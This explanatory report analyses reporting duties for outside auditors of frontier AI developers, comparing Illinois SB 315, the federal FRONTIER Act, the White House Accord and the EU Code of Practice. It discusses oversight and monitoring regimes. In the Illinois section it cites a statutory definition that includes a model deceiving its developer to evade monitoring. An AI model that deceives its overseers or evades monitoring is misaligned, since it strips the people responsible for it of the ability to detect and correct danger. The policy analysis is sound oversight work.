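# Statutory reporting duties for third-party auditors of frontier AI developers

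## Who audits frontier AI developers, and how audits moved from contracts into law

A statutory reporting duty legally requires an outside auditor of a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, to report certain findings to a named recipient, such as a regulator, by a set time. These duties are new. In the United States, outside scrutiny of these companies developed under private agreements, and the first two state laws on frontier AI, in California and New York, did not require audits. Illinois made audits compulsory in July 2026. Later that month, members of Congress proposed independent audits nationwide, and in September the White House and six companies agreed on a voluntary version.

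### The developer and its framework

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models with more computing power than a legal threshold. Computing power is only a rough measure of capability, but a company can measure it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. California's law covers any entity that has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, so it can apply to a company while training is still under way. New York's legislators first proposed covering models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. The final law follows California's on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which also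 exceed a revenue or spending threshold. There are few of these developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the federal bill, spoke of a "handful of companies" in a statement in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

California and New York require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the New York framework must define thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and explain how the developer tests for them. It must also describe the developer's safeguards and how the developer reviews them before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. The developer must review the framework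 at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning in these laws. Schwab (2026), in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, points out that New York's definition requires 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, which leaves out slower harms such as large-scale fraud or disinformation. She also sees a perverse incentive for developers to promise little, because they write their own frameworks and New York treats a breach of the framework as a violation of the law.

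### Who does the checking

Several kinds of people check on frontier developers, and press reports often use one word for all of them. To tell them apart, suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that exceeds a stated threshold.

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the model. Its staff give the model questions and tasks, try to get around its safeguards, and report how much help it gave. They do not need to assess the company. A third-party auditor checks the developer's claims, practices or systems against a stated standard and signs a conclusion. In the example, the auditor would check whether the tests took place before release, what the results were, who decided to go ahead, and whether the records support the company's account. An auditor may rely on an evaluator's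 results, and the same organisation may do both jobs, but a finding that the model gave little help on the day of the test does not by itself establish that the company kept its promise.

An embedded evaluator places staff inside the developer for a period. They can follow a test or a decision as it happens instead of reconstructing it afterwards, though they depend on the developer for daily cooperation. An internal audit team may read the same records as an outside auditor, but its members are employees who examine their colleagues' work.

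Government testers are public officials or work for them. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey has argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. For now, developers admit government testers voluntarily. An executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework under which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. A bill Gottheimer introduced in November would make National Security Agency review mandatory for covered models. That would be an inspection by the state, which is different from a private auditor's duty to report to the state.

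The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover outside assessment, evaluation, auditing and verification. All four are done by someone other than the developer, which could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that the company lacks. The explainer also warns that it remains very difficult to build a test of an AI system that reliably measures what the tester wants to measure, a problem that applies to all four.

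### Testing by contract

Frontier companies still conduct much of their own testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. When they brought in outside testers, they did so by agreement. The developer chose the tester and settled, in negotiation or simply by what it offered, which version of the model the tester would see, for how long, and with how much information about how the model worked. The agreement also covered who could publish the findings, which has become a point of dispute. A developer that disliked a tester's terms could look for another tester or go without one.

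A tester hired by the developer can still produce sound findings. A company that wants to know where its safeguards fail has good reason to give an outsider real access, and a National Law Review analysis of the White House Accord grants that an auditor chosen by the company can do a meaningful review. But readers of the published result often cannot tell what the tester requested but did not receive, or whether an earlier tester reached a less favorable conclusion. Some frameworks contain only weak commitments to outside review. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes one, "we may also solicit external expert input", and observes that nobody could meaningfully audit it.

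### The first laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier AI, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder successor, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law requires the most advanced developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk. It also creates channels for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. The law places these duties on the developer and does not require it to hire an auditor.

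New York came close to requiring audits by law. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes that the legislature would make in the new year. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill lost an audit requirement along the way. The NYU Stern Center attributes the removal to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, and MultiState reports that California's wording replaced much of the original text.

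On third parties, the amended bill published by the New York State Senate now requires only that a developer describe in its framework how it uses them. Schwab objects that this is merely a transparency rule, which a developer can satisfy equally well by hiring rigorous evaluators or perfunctory ones. The law also does not specify who is qualified to assess a developer or require anyone to send the results to the state.

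Illinois adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and from 2028 the leading developers must undergo a yearly outside audit of whether they comply with their own frameworks.

On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the stand-alone bill was drawn from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act's provisions include independent audits. California returned to the subject in September with laws on AI auditors themselves.

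Congress has moved more slowly than the states. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). After the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays that report and adds that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Without that limit, the act might override Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place.

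### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) It commits each company to four layers of control, whose wording Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces:

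1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that someone fixes any problem.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
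4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of the internal and external auditors and sees that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it is not legally binding. According to the National Law Review's analysis, it imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets up no certification. A company that skipped any of the four layers would break a promise but no legal rule. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies over possibly deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It might conceivably pursue a firm that advertised an audit it never had,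 but the offence would be the false advertising, not the failure to have an audit.

The third layer is the closest to the audits in the new laws, but its requirements are loose. A company may use an "auditor or evaluator", so it can choose an organisation that tests models but never assesses the company itself. "As intended" means as the company intends, so the assessment need not consider whether the controls are good enough. The accord sets no rules on an auditor's qualifications or independence and does not require the results to be published. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, but the accord does not specify what the committee must do about a serious one.

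At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). On that timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before the standards exist. The accord is still nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

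### Which companies backed what

The industry was divided on mandatory audits. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, while three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The trade groups argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards to audit against. The NYU Stern Center calls this argument weak because the audits start only in 2028 and check a developer against its own framework, which requires no consensus on what counts as safe. This answers the objection about standards fairly well but is less convincing on methods and auditors, since in the same article the Center asks the profession to improve its methods and suggests that the state issue guidance on what an adequate audit is. A legal deadline may still create the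 hoped-for supply of auditors.

OpenAI moved towards supporting federal rules over the summer. In June it published a blueprint for a national framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called on Congress to enact mandatory safety requirements. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that he later told lawmakers the company supported the audit provision of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. A spokesperson added that OpenAI had not endorsed the bill as a whole. The provision would require an independent organisation to find the company's safety protocols rigorous enough, which is a harder test than the one in Illinois.

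Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed the accord, which includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A company can sign the accord and still oppose every audit bill, because that sentence does not endorse any particular law.

Auditors may soon examine frontier developers either at the company's invitation or under a statute. Neither route necessarily requires the auditor to report to anyone besides its client. A legal duty to do so raises three questions. First, does the duty make an auditor legitimate, in the sense that people have reason to accept its conclusions? Legitimacy in this sense requires more than legal authority and differs from public approval. Second, how much more effective are auditors when a statute defines their task, and how much depends on what they can see inside the company? Third, what other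 conditions must the audit standard, the auditor's independence and the readiness of someone to act meet before a report makes a dangerous model less likely to do harm?

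## What an auditor's reporting duty consists of, and which laws impose one

The Illinois law requires an outside auditor to write a report on an AI developer, but the developer sends the report to the state after removing parts of it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, a licensed auditor of one of the biggest companies would send its findings to the government and the company at the same time. Of the two, only the FRONTIER Act would place a reporting duty on the auditor, and this difference affects what public officials learn and how soon.

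### Seven elements

In the earlier example, a developer promised to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose an outside auditor finds from the company's records that it released a model before finishing those tests. Whether anyone else outside the company learns of this depends on how the law settles seven points.

1. Who owes the duty. If the obligation to report falls on the developer, the auditor can do its own job perfectly and the government may still hear nothing.
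2. To whom. A law can name a regulator, a prosecutor, the company's board or the public. Without a named recipient, the auditor can satisfy the law by telling its client.
3. What triggers it. Some duties follow the calendar and require a report even when the auditor has found nothing wrong. Others begin when the auditor reaches a particular conclusion. A purely event-based duty has a weakness, since an official who hears nothing cannot tell a safe company from an inattentive auditor.
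4. What the report must contain. A bare verdict of "compliant" gives an official much less to work with than a list of failures, the evidence for them and the things the auditor could not examine.
5. The deadline, and the moment from which it runs. Seven days from the discovery of a problem is a stricter limit than seven days from the auditor's final conclusion about it.
6. Who else sees the report, and in what form. Other authorities and the public may receive the full text, a redacted copy or a summary.
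7. What happens to an auditor that stays silent. It might lose its licence, pay a fine, face a lawsuit or suffer nothing at all.

The first five elements define the duty. If a law leaves out the recipient or the deadline, nobody can tell when an auditor has broken it. The last two determine how effective the duty is in practice. An auditor that faces no penalty for withholding a required report still has a legal duty to submit it, but may have a client that wants the report kept short.

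### Obligations that resemble it

A duty to commission an audit falls on the developer, which must hire an auditor, let them work and usually do something with the result. This duty guarantees that an audit takes place, but does not by itself guarantee that the auditor reports the findings to anyone other than the developer.

Developers also have to report some things themselves. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a frontier developer must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The term is defined narrowly and covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An unfinished biological test probably doesn't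 qualify, however serious an auditor might think it.

Permission to report is weaker than a duty because the auditor can decline to use it. The FRONTIER Act contains both. An independent verification organization (IVO), the bill's term for a licensed private assessor, "may refer" any violation of the section on assessments to the US Attorney General. It "shall refer" to the Secretary of Commerce any case in which it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill therefore allows an IVO not to tell prosecutors about a lesser violation, although the IVO might still have to describe the facts in its regular report.

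Illinois's whistleblower rules protect people who choose to report but require nobody to do so. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who warns the authorities of a specific and substantial danger or of a breach of the Act. The term means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition alone might cover someone on an auditor's staff, but the surrounding provisions, on notices in the developer's workplaces and an anonymous channel inside the company, fit only the developer's own employees. The Act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect people who disclose violations in good faith, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An audit firm cannot meet any reporting duty of its own by relying on its staff or its client's staff to come forward.

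### Illinois: the auditor writes and the developer sends

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Its audit requirement covers large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Each of these developers must hire a third party to perform an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first reaches that size, whichever is later.

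The enrolled text of the Act, which both chambers passed and sent to the governor, calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. Law firms disagree on what the audit covers. Some describe it as an audit of compliance with the whole Act, others as an audit of the developer's frontier AI framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) refers more generally to an annual audit of developers' "compliance".

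The auditor must check the developer's compliance with all of section 10, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework. The section also requires the developer to produce transparency reports on new models and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the 72-hour rule on incidents in section 15, the annual disclosure statement in section 18 or the protection of whistleblowers in section 20.

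The audit can still cover some breaches of section 15, because a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer writes in its framework that it will notify the state within 72 hours and then fails to, it has broken both the framework and section 15, so the failure falls within the audit. A developer can avoid this by keeping its framework vague about notification.

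The contents of the report are where the Illinois law is most exact. The auditor must set out:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and the reasons for it, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real power;
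- who worked on the audit, what conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor managed them;
- the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed.

The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. In the example of the unfinished biological test, if the early release was a material deviation, the auditor would have to record it and say why it happened. The words "substantially" and "material" leave room for judgement, so an auditor might reasonably omit a test that finished an hour late.

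The text is much less detailed about delivery. It requires the auditor to "produce" a report but does not name a recipient, although the next steps depend on the developer receiving it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The auditor has no deadline. The annual requirement applies to hiring the auditor, so on the wording alone a developer could hire one late in 2028 and receive the report well into 2029. The state might then wait up to 30 more days for its copy.

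The Act gives officials no right to read what the developer redacts from the report. They can ask the developer for access, but the same clause keeps the redactions in place. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

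Section 15 exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General from the state's freedom of information law, along with any of the auditor's working papers they hold. The legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes have these documents. A developer could hand them over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain them in a lawsuit or through investigative powers under other laws, which the Act leaves intact. But the exemption does not give officials the power to demand the documents. The preserved copy is therefore most useful once officials already have a reason to investigate, and the redactions may hide that reason from them.

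Under the Illinois arrangement, having the developer rather than the auditor deliver the signed report arguably makes little difference for plain breaches of procedure. A developer that fails to publish the report or send it to the state faces a fine, and it would struggle to pass off as a trade secret a sentence saying that it released a model before testing it. The arrangement works less well for technical findings, such as how testers got past a safeguard. Developers can most easily justify removing these on security grounds, but an official would need them to judge how serious the breach was.

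The Act also does not require the auditor to raise an alarm between reports. If the auditor discovers the unfinished test in the second week of its work and believes the model is dangerous, it has no duty to tell the state and no express permission to do so. The Act does let the developer impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor to protect secrets, security and public safety, so an auditor that wanted to warn the agency would have to consider whether it was breaking its contract.

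The Act's penalties for reporting and auditing failures all fall on developers, so an auditor that wrote a careless report, or never finished one, would owe the state nothing under the Act. Measured against the seven elements, the Illinois law has a trigger and detailed contents, but it sets no recipient or deadline for the auditor and no penalty if the auditor fails to report. It requires developers to commission an audit and auditors to write down the result.

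### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers of outside scrutiny. The lower tier, in section 4(c), applies to large frontier developers and copies most of the Illinois audit provisions nearly word for word, including those on the report's contents, the lead auditor's signature and the 30 days allowed for publication.

The federal bill covers a different set of companies than Illinois does. Under the bill, a developer is "large" if over the previous 36 months it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A young company that spends heavily and sells little could therefore be subject to the federal audit while staying far below the Illinois threshold.

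The federal audit is also narrower, because it checks only whether the developer complied with its published framework. An Illinois auditor would have to consider a misleading transparency report, but the federal audit does not cover one unless the framework deals with the subject.

Here too the developer transmits the report, sending a redacted copy to the US Attorney General, the attorneys general of states that have opted in, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would oversee most of the scheme. Section 4(c)(5) also gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to the report on request, but again redacted, so at first sight the federal government would be no better placed than Illinois.

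Section 4(f)(2)(C) changes that by requiring a developer that redacts anything it publishes under section 4 to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The rule covers the audit report because section 4 requires the developer to publish it. The rule can be reconciled with section 4(c)(5), which calls for redactions consistent with subsection (f), because the duty to send the full copy is part of subsection (f). On this reading, the Under Secretary receives the complete report without having to ask, while the Attorney General receives only the redacted one.

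A developer could argue instead that a specific rule about audit reports should prevail over a general rule about redactions. Oddly, the Under Secretary would then hold full copies of everything developers wrote about themselves but no full copy of the audit report, the only document written by an outsider. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding a short clause. They could also add a deadline, which section 4(f)(2)(C) lacks.

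The full copy is an improvement over Illinois, where the corresponding subsection requires the developer only to keep the unredacted information. The duty still falls on the developer, so if the developer sent nothing, the auditor would not break any rule by staying silent.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

Section 5 applies to very large frontier developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over 36 months. Each would have to retain an IVO for "ongoing assessment" of whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, which is an adequacy assessment. These developers would also face the compliance audit, because the bill's obligations are cumulative.

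Section 5 places the duty on the auditor. The IVO must submit each assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot redact the government's copy or hold it back for a month. The bill does not stop an IVO from discussing a draft with the developer first, which auditors may need to do to correct factual errors. The developer could therefore still argue for softer wording before the report is final.

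The IVO decides how often to report based on how severe the risks are and how quickly they are changing, but it must report at least once every six months. The Under Secretary can require an extra report at any time, for example after a critical safety incident or to check whether the developer has made the changes the IVO recommended.

Each report must describe the scope of the work, the period covered, the materials and the methods. It must also disclose any limits on what the IVO could examine, which is not on the list for the compliance audit. The report must then give an assessment of adequacy, any failure or material weakness, and the actions that would correct it. A responsible officer must certify, among other things, that the report is accurate and omits no material information, which makes it harder to excuse a deliberate omission as a matter of emphasis.

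State attorneys general who opt in may also receive a version of the report, and the US Attorney General can obtain the full text and supporting materials on request. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The bill exempts the government's copies from the federal Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist would have to rely on the public version, though officials could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they thought too broad.

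Within 14 days of each report, the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give the developer a signed opinion on whether those plans are adequate. By day 30 the developer must send a post-assessment report that includes the opinion to the Under Secretary, who by then has had the original findings for a month.

The main sanction for an IVO that fails to report is the loss of its licence. The Under Secretary's regulations must require revocation when an IVO fails to comply with section 5. The bill sets no fine for an IVO that fails to report, because the daily penalties in section 5 apply to very large frontier developers, not to IVOs. A separate clause forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting information in a report, but it carries no penalty of its own and does not cover an IVO that sends no report.

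The Attorney General may seek an injunction "ensuring compliance with the provisions of this section", and a court might read those words as covering an IVO that withholds a report, although they appear under the heading "Developer violations". People injured in a catastrophe could also sue an IVO, but only for wilful misconduct, because the bill otherwise makes licensed IVOs immune.

The bill gives an IVO a self-interested reason to report. If a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, the Under Secretary must revoke its licence unless the IVO can show that it had identified the failure in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry the remedy out. Losing the licence would be serious for an organisation whose main business is this work. The rule may also encourage an IVO to report every conceivable weakness and remedy, which would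 leave the Under Secretary to work out which ones matter.

### How long a changed finding takes to reach the government

A six-monthly report can go out of date within days, for instance when users discover an unexpected ability in a model. Section 5(i) therefore requires a supplemental report if the IVO determines that its earlier finding of adequate safeguards no longer holds, that the remedies it recommended would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told the government has become untrue or misleading.

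Suppose an IVO reports in January that a developer's safeguards are adequate, but determines on 1 March, after new tests, that they are not. If everyone takes the full time allowed, the timeline is as follows.

| Latest date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 3 | If the risk is imminent, the IVO refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can consider an emergency order |
| 8 March | 7 | The IVO sends its supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer |
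| 15 March | 14 | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do |
| 22 March | 21 | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 29 March | 28 | The developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary |

The government learns of the problem within a week, or within 72 hours if the danger is imminent. It may wait three more weeks to learn whether the developer's answer satisfies the IVO, and it receives that opinion through the developer. If the developer never replies, the IVO has no answer to assess. The developer would then risk a fine, and the Under Secretary could order a further assessment, but the bill does not require the IVO to report the missing reply immediately.

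In the imminent case, the referral goes instead to the Secretary, who alone can issue emergency orders. The supplemental report goes to the Under Secretary and may arrive four days after the referral, though the two officials would presumably communicate.

Both deadlines run from the IVO's own determination. If its testers saw the first signs of trouble on 10 February but did not confirm them until 1 March, the seven days would still begin on 1 March. This makes sense because a rule that ran from the first suspicion would send the Under Secretary many false alarms. But the bill itself does not limit how long an IVO may take to reach a determination, so an IVO that is reluctant to upset its client can delay by running more tests. The regulations could partly address this with a separate deadline for telling the government about a serious finding that the IVO has not yet confirmed.

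Under the Illinois law, the state could wait about a year to learn of the same discovery, compared with a week under section 5. If an auditor reports no material deviations on 1 February, and new tests on 1 March show that the safeguards do not work as the framework describes, the auditor does not have to revise its report or tell anyone. If the next report arrives on 1 February of the following year, the developer has until 3 March to publish it and send the state a redacted copy.

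That comparison is slightly unfair to Illinois, because the auditor may well have finished its work by 1 March. It is hired for a yearly audit, not to monitor the model in between, so a seven-day deadline would add little when the auditor would rarely be there to notice a change. Section 5 can use short deadlines because it also requires ongoing assessment. A yearly review of the records is a sensible way to check whether a company followed its procedures over a period, as the Illinois audit does, but it is too slow for a model that has become more dangerous since the last review.

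### Where the federal bill stands

None of these federal duties is in force. The House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Representative Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of his AI package might form a single bill ready for a floor vote in December. Trahan's rewritten version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced, so the deadlines above may change.

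After enactment, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules under section 5. Very large developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the first licence being issued to an IVO with capacity to take a client. If no organisation qualified, this duty would never begin. The compliance audit requirement would apply a year after enactment, regardless of licensing.

As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party auditing. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A federal audit of the framework alone would then replace Illinois's audit of all of section 10, though the largest companies would face stricter scrutiny from an IVO. Illinois's law already lets the state agency accept compliance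 with a federal law in place of compliance with the state's, on conditions that include independent audits substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's own.

### California and Connecticut: who may audit

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not meet the first element of the definition because they require no audits. The two laws that California added in September concern auditors.

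AB 1405, which sets up a registration scheme for AI auditors, became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Its earlier drafts show how such a scheme can regulate auditors closely without requiring them to report to the state. A California Assembly analysis of the 2025 version defines a "covered audit" as one that another state statute already requires an independent third party to perform. Under that definition, AB 1405 would apply to an audit of a frontier developer only if another California law required that audit.

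An earlier version of California's AB 1405 had the auditor submit its detailed report to the company under audit, according to a summary by LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service. The March 2026 version also barred unauthorised disclosure of information, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-generated summary. Under those two rules, an auditor would owe its findings to its client and would need some other legal authority to take them to the state. The March 2026 version had a state agency handle reports of misconduct, but only misconduct by auditors. The legislature went on amending the bill, whose title changed from "enrollment" to "registration", so the final law may differ on any of these points.

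SB 813, the second California law, was signed on the same day as AB 1405, although some essays written before September describe it as a failed bill. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of the statutes of 2026. The law adds a chapter on artificial intelligence to the state's Government Code. Senator Jerry McNerney's original 2025 version would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, similar to the IVOs in the federal bill.

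Designation establishes which bodies are fit to assess a developer. Whether a designated body must also report its findings to the state depends on the terms of the scheme. The same is true of Connecticut's pilot for IVOs and Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26. In addition, an executive order directs state agencies and would normally need a statute behind it to bind a private auditor.

### The EU's Code of Practice

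The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to health, safety or security. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies choose whether to sign it.

A signatory commits to having qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to its own staff. The Code waives this requirement if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory searched for suitable evaluators in good time and found none. Either way, the signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. It must include any available reports from the outside evaluators or, if it used none,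 explain why.

All of these obligations fall on the company. The evaluator, which is not quite an auditor, has no duties to the AI Office under the Code. One advantage of the Code over the Illinois law is that it ties the outside findings to the release of a particular model, so the regulator should have them at about the time the public gets access, rather than at some point in the following year.

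The AI Act gives outside experts two other routes to the regulator. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and they report to the Commission because they work for it. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office may also send it a "qualified alert" about a suspected risk. This too is a permission rather than a duty, although the panel has less reason than a hired auditor to keep quiet because no developer is its client.

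### The duties compared

| Element | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | FRONTIER Act, section 5 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report to the government | The developer | The developer | The IVO | The developer |
| To whom | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | Under Secretary, US Attorney General and opted-in state attorneys general | Under Secretary, and the developer at the same time; the Secretary if a risk is imminent | AI Office |
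| Trigger | Yearly audit | Yearly audit | At least every six months; a changed finding; an imminent risk; an official request | Release of a model |
| Contents | Compliance with section 10, deviations, internal controls | Compliance with the framework, deviations, internal controls | Adequacy of safeguards, weaknesses, remedies, limits on the work | The company's report on the model, with any available outside evaluations |
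| Deadline | 30 days after the developer receives the audit report | 30 days after the developer receives the audit report | 7 days after a changed finding; 72 hours after finding an imminent risk | Normally by the time of release |
| What others see | Public: summary and redacted report | Public: summary and redacted report. The Under Secretary also gets the full text | Public: summary and redacted report. US Attorney General: full text on request | Outside reports go to the AI Office; publication varies |
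| Sanction for a silent auditor | None | None | Loss of licence; possibly an injunction | None under the Code |
| Reporting duty on the auditor? | No, only a duty to write a report | No, only a duty to write a report | Yes | No |
| Status in December 2026 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Bill in committee | Bill in committee | In use by companies that signed |

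## What a statute changes that a contract does not

An auditor working under contract needs its client's cooperation to begin and usually its client's consent to publish. The argument for putting the auditor's task into law starts from that dependence:

1. Under a contract, the developer can delay the auditor's work, edit the results or end the engagement.
2. A statute takes those powers away.
3. So more of what auditors find reaches people who can act on it.

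Events in the autumn of 2026 largely support the first step. The second is true of only some statutes. The third holds only if auditors still find as much once companies know that auditors must report what they find.

### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies then negotiated terms with evaluators, and in October Reuters reported that the companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish.

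The report relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that an evaluator's staff could carry proprietary information to a rival. One of them said the parties were also discussing whether employees should watch the embedded teams at work, and whether an evaluator embedded at one company should have to stay out of the others during that time.

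Neither company accepted this account in full. Anthropic said the account did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms it had not worked with. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

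Anthropic concedes a good deal in its answer. A company with the right to approve a report can also refuse to approve it, and a new firm is probably the least able to object. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. The terms could change in three days, which suggests that companies respond to pressure even without a law, but also that the terms could change back.

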